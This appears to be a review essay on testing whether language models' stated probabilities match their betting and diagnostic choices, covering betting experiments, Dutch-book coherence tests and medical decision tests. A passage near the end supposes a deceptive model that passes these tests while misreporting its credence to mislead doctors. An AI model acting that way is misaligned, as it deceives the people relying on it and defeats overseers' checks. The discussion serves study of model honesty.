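Some researchers let the model decide how much to bet, hoping that larger bets will reveal stronger beliefs. But the best bet size also depends heavily on the model's utility function. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) works out the best bets for different utility functions. Suppose a model has 100 dollars and a credence of 0.6 in an event, and the market price is 0.5. With linear utility, it should put all 100 dollars on Yes. With logarithmic utility, it should put 60 on Yes and 40 on No, which amounts to a bet of 20 dollars on Yes. The model favours Yes in both cases, so the side it bets on is better evidence of its belief than the size of the bet.

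In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer mathematical questions correctly, and could stake between 1 and 100,000 coins of an invented currency on each prediction at even odds. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, compared with 99% for stakes of 40,000 or more.

The stakes clearly carried information about confidence. But they don't fit a bettor valuing coins linearly, even though the prompt told the models to maximise their final balance. Four fifths of the bets were between 1,001 and 40,000 coins, whereas a risk-neutral bettor would have staked 100,000 coins on as many of its surest predictions as it could afford and a single coin on each of the rest.

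Other models' stakes have been less informative. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a gambling task in which two models bet about 90% whatever the odds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models state probabilities for all 104 matches and bet up to 100 virtual dollars on each. Grok's stakes rose with its confidence in the outcome it bet on (a correlation of 0.85), while Claude Opus 4.8's fell slightly (−0.20).

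Claude's pattern isn't necessarily a mistake. A bettor with logarithmic utility and $100 should stake $8.75 on an outsider priced at 0.20 if it thinks the chance is 0.27, but only $2.50 on a favourite priced at 0.60 if it thinks the chance is 0.61. The stake depends on the difference between the bettor's probability and the price. Ding and colleagues compare Grok to a bettor who follows this rule, but Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that difference.

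### Betting against a stated belief

Pal and colleagues assigned each model a utility in the prompt so that they would not have to guess it. They took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They first measured each model's belief without showing it a market price. In one version, the model ended its answer with a probability and repeated the number in a second turn. In the other, it answered only "T" or "F", and they divided the probability of the token "T" by the combined probability of both tokens.

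A separate prompt then gave the model a market probability for the same question and 100 dollars to bet with, and told it to maximise either a linear or a logarithmic utility function. It also said that no real money was involved. For logarithmic utility, if the model's credence in Yes is p and the market price m is lower, the best stake is a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its money. The price of Yes in the revenue question was 0.454, so a model with a credence of 0.554 should have bet 18.30 dollars on Yes.

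In every version, each model bet on the side favoured by its measured belief at most 79% of the time. The GPT models bet against their belief more often than with it. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were on average further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. A model usually chose the same side whether the prompt assigned it linear or logarithmic utility, with a correlation of 85 to 90%, so chance alone doesn't explain the mismatch between bets and beliefs.

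Across this experiment and others on whether models act on their confidence, Pal and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between performance on a task and consistency. Calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, was a poor guide to consistency. On average, the probabilities that models stated in words had a lower calibration error than those taken from the tokens (0.127 against 0.428), but they also matched the models' actions less well, with a consistency score of 0.361 against 0.472.

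### Why the beliefs and the bets disagree

One explanation is that the model's belief changed between the measurement and the bet. The betting prompt told the model to form its own estimate, and by then it had seen the market price. Suppose it first estimated 0.48, then saw a price of 0.454 and revised its estimate to 0.44. It would bet on No, which conflicts with its first estimate but fits its revised one. A model that adopted the market's probability would have no reason to favour either side, but the prompt would still require it to bet.

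This explanation would account for many mismatches where the belief was close to the price, but fewer where they were far apart. It would also help explain why Barkan and colleagues found that choices fitted the stated chances so well, since their models gave both in one reply. But a model may also choose to agree with a number it has just written, so the close fit doesn't prove that the stated chance caused the choice.

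A model might instead misunderstand the bet. Pal and colleagues checked this with a fair coin and a market price of 0.25 for heads, and most models bet correctly. However, one worked example in the coin prompt wrongly recommended betting 13.30 dollars on No for a model that put the chance of Yes at 0.15 when the market put it at 0.25. The formula gives (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 40 dollars. But mistakes about size can't explain why a model bets on the wrong side, and choosing a side only requires comparing two numbers, so misunderstanding is the least convincing explanation for the models that passed the coin test.

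The models' choices could also reflect something other than belief, such as a habit of betting on Yes. The only worked example in the published Metaculus prompt was a bet on Yes, which might encourage such a habit. A habit would also explain why the models' choices were so similar under both utility functions.

The experimenter could separate habit from belief by offering the same question at many market prices. A model acting on a credence of 0.48 should bet on Yes when the price is below 0.48 and on No when it is above, while a model with a habit of betting on Yes would do so at every price. The price at which a model switched would be its betting quotient, and repeating the test with stakes of $10 and $10,000 instead of $100 would show whether the quotient depends on the stake. But if the model treats the market price as evidence, each new price may change the credence the experimenter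 is trying to measure.

Pal and colleagues find it plausible that their methods miss the belief a model acts on, but also that a model may have no fixed confidence at all. If it has none, a better way of asking won't remove the disagreement.

### Dutch books without any bets

A simpler test is whether a model's stated probabilities agree with one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this test on 15 models, using questions about share prices. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session, so they couldn't see their other answers.

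Andrews and Sarkar treated these probabilities as prices and used a linear program to find the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. An opponent who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes about 0.011 dollars whatever the return.

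Without a limit on the total stake, an opponent could make the profit as large as he liked by multiplying every bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also looks for Dutch books, therefore records only whether one exists. With the limit, the profit is also the minimum amount by which at least one probability must change to make the set coherent. In the example, raising each narrow probability by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount is enough.

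The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's answers therefore needed corrections of about 0.2 percentage points, and Mistral's about 20. The other 13 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between them. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

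GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities at once. It usually increased, in some cases tenfold, when they added an irrelevant note from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark that the user had about 10% of their savings in the company. That stake might reasonably affect what the user would pay for a bet, but it is no reason for the model's probabilities to be inconsistent with one another.

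Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the numbers are credences. A program that simply reported how often past returns fell in each range would be perfectly coherent, as would one that gave each range a probability of 0.25 for every stock. Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its "true" beliefs. De Finetti's subject named her prices knowing that she would have to trade at them. These models only answered questions, so a model could pass the test and still bet against every probability it had given.

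## Whether a model's reported probabilities explain its choices

Pal and colleagues had to assign each model a utility function in the prompt to compare its bets with its stated probabilities. A bet inconsistent with the two could mean that the model didn't believe its stated probability or that it ignored the assigned utility function. Yamin and colleagues remove the second possibility by not assuming any particular utility function. They ask whether any reasonably rational agent, whatever it wanted, could believe the stated probabilities and make the model's choices.

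The examples are medical. In one conversation, the model reads a description of a patient and states the probability that the patient has, for instance, heart disease. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and either makes a diagnosis or defers. The experimenter also knows whether the patient is really ill. Because the model can start each conversation afresh, stating a probability in one doesn't influence its decision in the other, whereas in experiments on people, stating a belief can affect what they do next because they can't forget having answered.

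### Who counts as near-rational

An agent who strictly maximises expected utility makes the same choice every time, unless two options tie. Language models often don't, so Yamin and colleagues allow for some randomness. Their agent gives each action a a probability q(a), and picks these probabilities to maximise

[sum over actions of q(a) × expected utility of a] − C(q),

where C is a penalty that discourages the agent from putting all the probability on one action. With one common penalty, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its expected utility. Suppose that diagnosing illness is better than the only alternative by 4p − 2 units, where p is the agent's credence that the patient is ill. The agent then diagnoses illness 50% of the time when p is 0.5, 73% of the time when p is 0.75, and 88% of the time when it is certain.

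With a different penalty, the agent weighs expected utility against departing from its default behaviour, much as developers often train language models to do. The tests below apply to every agent of this kind, even if the experimenter doesn't know the penalty or the utilities.

### Whether the choice reveals more than the number

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, and 60 of them are ill. In the other conversation, it diagnoses illness in 50 of the 200. If 0.3 sums up all the model's information about each patient's chance of illness, its diagnoses can't have separated the ill patients from the healthy ones, so about 30% of the 50 should be ill, and about 30% of the other 150.

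Now suppose that 30 of the 50 are ill, but only 30 of the other 150. The model gave all 200 patients the same probability, yet those it picked out were more likely to be ill, so it had information that the probability left out. Yamin and colleagues express the requirement as conditional independence, meaning that the choice should carry no further information about the truth once the stated probability is known.

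The agent's utilities make no difference here. If it has the same credence for all 200 patients and wants the same things in each case, it has the same chance of diagnosing illness in each. This is also true of an agent that counts losses double or gives too much weight to small probabilities, so risk aversion can't explain a failure. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate either. If 60% of the 200 patients were ill, the model would still pass as long as the share was 60% both among those it diagnosed as ill and among the rest.

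But a model can fail the test even if it acts on its credences. It might have a credence of 0.27 for some patients and 0.33 for others, and round both to 0.3. Its choices would then carry information that the rounding had removed. Its answers may also be noisy; when Yamin and colleagues repeated the probability question, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.1. A model that acted on a steadier credence than it stated would fail for that reason alone. Averaging repeated answers before running the test would help show how much of a failure is due to noise.

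### Whether the number moves the choice

An agent that states random numbers and acts at random passes the independence test, because its choices carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which requires choices to shift steadily as the stated probability rises.

If the only options were to diagnose illness or health, the model would simply have to diagnose illness more often at higher probabilities. But it can also defer, and it may reasonably do that most often in the middle of the range, as in this invented example:

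| Stated probability | Diagnoses illness | Defers | Diagnoses health | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.175 |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| High | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.825 |

The last column gives each action a weight, equal to how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if they are healthy. An action's expected utility is its utility for a healthy patient plus p times its weight, so a rise in p raises expected utility most for the actions with the largest weights. The average weight of the chosen actions should therefore rise with p. Here the weights are 1 for diagnosing illness, ½ for deferring and 0 for diagnosing health, and the average rises by 0.325 at each step.

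The experimenter doesn't know the real weights, so he uses a linear program to find the weights, on a scale from 0 to 1, that make the smallest rise as large as possible. In the example, it would find the weights in the table and return 0.325. A positive result means the choices are strictly monotone, and zero means the average never has to fall but doesn't always rise. If the result is negative, no utilities fit the choices.

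### What the two tests leave open

Yamin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model passes both tests if and only if some agent of the kind they describe (with a slightly looser condition on the penalty) could truly hold the stated probabilities and produce exactly the same data. The same equivalence holds for Echenique and Saito's test, which applies to purchases of claims. An experimenter could refute the stated probabilities of a model that passes only by collecting other data or assuming more about the model's preferences.

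The proof allows utility to depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the description of the patient. Without this restriction, every pattern of choices would pass, because one could explain the choices without any belief about illness by assigning the agent one unit of utility for whatever it did with each description.

But the restriction means that the test can count a difference in values as a difference in belief. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.3 that each of 200 patients is ill, and accurately reports it. Half the patients are older and half are younger, and 40% of the older patients are ill, compared with 20% of the younger ones. The model treats a missed diagnosis as worse for an older person, so it diagnoses illness in 80 of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones. Of the 100 patients it diagnoses as ill, 36 are ill, compared with 24 of the other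 100. The model therefore fails the independence test, although its reports match its credences. Yamin and colleagues accept this consequence because, they argue, nobody could tell such an agent apart from one that has the extra information about illness, and they choose to call the difference a belief.

The tests are also weak checks on the size of the stated numbers. When there are only two possibilities, such as ill and healthy, the independence test depends only on which patients receive the same number, and the monotonicity test depends only on the order of the numbers. Suppose a model has credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three groups of patients but always states half its credence, giving 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. The groups and their order are unchanged, so the model passes whenever it would have passed by stating its actual credences and making the same choices.

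A model that stated its credence in *health* when asked about illness could still pass the tests. The program would reverse the weights, and so describe an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses. We would reject that description because we assume that a medical model is trying to be right, but the tests were meant to avoid assumptions about what it wants. The experimenter could check whether about 30% of the patients given 0.3 are ill, but because an honest model can be wrong, this would measure the accuracy of the numbers rather than the model's honesty.

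### Sixteen combinations

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The heart disease data came from hospital records and the diabetes data from a US health survey. For fever and infant crying, they used Bayesian networks built by an expert in paediatric medicine. These networks model how symptoms and conditions depend on one another.

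To record a choice, they asked the model whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "No" to the first question as a deferral.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict illness from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from the stated probability and the model's choice. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced squared error on new cases.

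| | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | about 30% |

A negative figure means that adding the choice made the predictions worse. The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. It averaged about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama.

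Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but not for heart disease, where DeepSeek's choices carried a good deal of information that wasn't in its reported probabilities. Some of the zero discrepancies may also make the models look more consistent than they are, because choices that hardly vary can't carry much information. In later work on the same tasks, the researchers found that models almost always deferred in some settings.

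Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues replaced each stated probability with a corrected one that better matched how often patients were ill, without reversing the order of any two patients. All 16 combinations still failed. This is expected, because a correction based only on the stated number can't add information that the number lacked.

The models did better on the monotonicity test. Nine combinations were strictly monotone, six were consistent with weak monotonicity, and only Llama on fever violated it, by a small margin (−0.011). Llama on infant crying had the best monotonicity score, 0.266, but the strongest remaining link between choice and illness on the researchers' main measure. Its choices followed its stated probabilities closely but also depended on information that those probabilities omitted.

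Neither test requires the stated probabilities to be coherent with one another. Yamin and colleagues checked this separately. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.3 chance of heart disease and a 0.5 chance of a particular heart-trace abnormality. It also puts the chance of disease at 0.4 with the abnormality and 0.3 without it, which implies an overall chance of 0.35 rather than 0.3. The models typically made larger errors of this kind than a simple statistical program did, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

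### Naming a penalty

Ramsey worried that offering a bet might change the opinion it was meant to measure. Yamin and colleagues checked for a similar effect by telling the models that their estimates would be scored by squared error, the rule de Finetti favoured.

| | Standard deviation between repeats | Typical change when the prompt names the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
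| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Naming the rule in the prompt changed the answers of the GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek no more than ordinary variation did. Llama's answers changed a lot, most of all on diabetes, where they varied by only 0.04 between repeats but moved by 0.25 when the prompt named the rule. Naming the rule may have changed Llama's estimate or only the number it reported, and the data don't show which of its answers was closer to the estimate it acted on.

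The other models' answers stayed steady, which is reassuring about this particular prompt but doesn't prove that their original answers were honest. A model that gives no weight to the penalty would keep its answer even if that answer was dishonest.

A prompt that lists penalties for different mistakes has a larger effect. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed up the tests on the same four tasks. Before asking for a probability, some prompts listed separate penalties for missing an illness, raising a false alarm and deferring. These penalties have no bearing on whether a patient is ill, yet DeepSeek's stated probabilities typically moved by 0.16, compared with 0.09 between repeats, and Llama's moved by 0.22. For every model except Llama, probabilities stated after the penalties also did worse on a version of the independence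 test. An experimenter who describes the stakes before asking for a belief may therefore get a number that partly reflects the stakes.

### Working backwards to the costs of error

The follow-up's main purpose was to infer how bad each model treats different mistakes as being. Yamin and colleagues took the probability from the plain prompt as the model's credence p. The expected cost of each action is then:

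- (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, for diagnosing illness;
- p × the cost of a missed illness, for diagnosing health;
- a fixed cost, for deferring.

The fitted costs are those that best explain the model's choices, assuming that it chose lower-cost actions more often. Only their ratios are meaningful.

Suppose a model that can't defer switches from diagnosing health to diagnosing illness when its stated probability of illness is 0.2. The expected losses from the two diagnoses are equal at that point, so a missed illness must be 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the model states half its credence, it switches at a credence of 0.4, and the ratio is only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The choices are the same in both cases. The experimenter gets 4 only by assuming that the stated probability equals the model's credence, which is the same circularity as in Barkan and colleagues' utility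 curves.

Yamin and colleagues checked how errors in the stated probabilities would affect their results. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the main cost ratios by no more than 2.5%, and averaging five answers changed them by less than 2%. These checks deal well with random error, which mostly cancels out over many patients, but averaging over patients wouldn't remove the systematic error produced by a model that always understated its credence.

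Yamin and colleagues also asked the models to state their own costs. Combined with the stated probabilities, these costs matched only 24% of GPT-5's decisions with minimal reasoning and 58% with high reasoning, while the inferred costs matched 82% and 75%. They conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions, but the gap for minimal reasoning is too wide for this to explain all of it.

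The circularity matters most when the researchers change the model's information. In one condition, they pasted the model's own earlier estimate into the diagnosis prompt. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions consistent with the best-fitting costs rose from 75% to 100%. If the model had already been acting on that estimate, its decisions should have stayed much the same. Across the models, pasting in a probability also changed the inferred costs substantially, making deferral appear more costly.

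Yamin and colleagues say that giving a model a probability changes its effective preferences as well as its information. They may be right, but their method assumes that the stated probability was the model's credence all along, so it has to treat any change in behaviour that the probability doesn't explain as a change in preferences. The model may instead have been acting on a different credence, or on none, until it saw the number in the prompt.

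Another result makes this alternative more plausible. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the models' decisions would improve if they kept their inferred costs but had the correct probabilities, then gave them those probabilities. The predicted and actual improvements had a weak negative correlation (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions, but these predictions were then partly based on the same decisions they were tested against. The method had more support when prompts told a model which costs to use, with a correlation of 0.56 between the actual improvements and predictions made without the new decisions.

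### Recovering both from choices

An experimenter could estimate credences and utilities together from choices rather than trust the stated probability. Helzner tried this with simulated agents and language models, and also works out when it is possible. In Helzner's model, the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their expected utilities, multiplied by a number for how reliably the agent follows expected utility. If the experimenter knows the expected utilities and they aren't all equal, the choices determine that number, but separating credences from utilities is harder.

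Gambles with stated probabilities help in principle, because their expected utilities depend only on the agent's utilities if the agent accepts the stated chances. Helzner proves that choices between sufficiently varied gambles determine every utility. With three possible outcomes, the agent needs at least three gambles, and they must differ in more than one direction. If each gamble only shifts some probability from the worst outcome to the best, the choices don't determine the utility of the one in between.

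This proof assumes that the experimenter knows the exact probability of every choice, which would take an unlimited number of answers. In simulations with a realistic number of choices, including such gambles narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1% compared with using the same number of ordinary choices. The proof also assumes that the agent acts on the chances stated in the prompt, but the models that bet on kosti's die didn't always do so.

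Even if the utilities are known, the choices may not determine the credences. Helzner's model calculates the credences for each option from numerical features of the option's description, and the experimenter needs at least as many independent comparisons as there are unknown weights on those features. With three outcomes and two features there are four unknown weights, so the experimenter needs at least five different options, and more features require more options. Yamin and colleagues accept the stated probability, which lets them estimate costs that choices alone might not reveal, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the stated probability.

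### Whether the model uses the belief

Passing both tests does not prove that a model believes its stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to a failure to refute that claim, and that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. For example, the model that states half its credence could make doctors think their patients were safer than it believed them to be, while basing its own diagnoses on its actual credence. Andrews similarly warns that a model can satisfy axioms of rationality while pursuing misaligned objectives.

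Yamin and colleagues present their work as a way of testing a condition from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024). Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone, partly because a model can't be paid for a bet and may not care about money. They propose looking for an internal representation of truth instead. To count as a belief, this representation should be reasonably accurate, coherent, and much the same across topics, and the model should *use* it to produce its output.

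They describe how an experimenter could check whether a model uses a representation by changing it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who is going out in the rain and could also take a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter finds the internal activity that seems to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and pushes it towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Researchers have run a similar test on simple statements about cities, checking whether the change makes a model worse at telling true statements from false ones.

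The tests on medical decisions can't establish use in this sense. The model stated its probability in a separate conversation, so the stated number can't have caused the diagnosis. If the two are related, something in the model influenced both, and only intervening on the model's internal activity could show directly what that was. But the tests also work on closed models, whose internal activity outsiders can't see, and can show that a stated probability leaves out information the model acts on.

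Looking inside a model has its own difficulties. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier experiment with probes, small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. The probes were more than 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60% accurate once the set included statements containing "not". They had apparently learned to detect something that was only correlated with truth in the original statements.

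Finding the right representation of a model's beliefs also wouldn't reveal what the model was trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that having more true beliefs makes an honest model better at telling the truth and a deceptive one better at deceiving. An experimenter who doesn't know whether a model is honest or deceptive can't predict how a change in its beliefs should change its answers.

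Wilder, one of the researchers behind the medical tests, reads the results more positively. In *Do LLMs have beliefs*, he writes that strong models come "pretty close (though not 100%)" to satisfying the conditions, and that it is therefore useful to describe them as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks like these. He also asks whether the belief would belong to the underlying model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model in the middle of a particular conversation.

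A model could fail the independence test even if it acts consistently on one set of credences within each role it plays. It might play a cautious adviser when someone asks for a probability and a decisive doctor when someone asks for a diagnosis, and the test compares the number from the first role with the decision from the second. Giving both conversations the same role, as an experimenter should when measuring credences and utilities, would reduce this problem but might not remove it, because the difference between the questions could be enough to bring out different roles.
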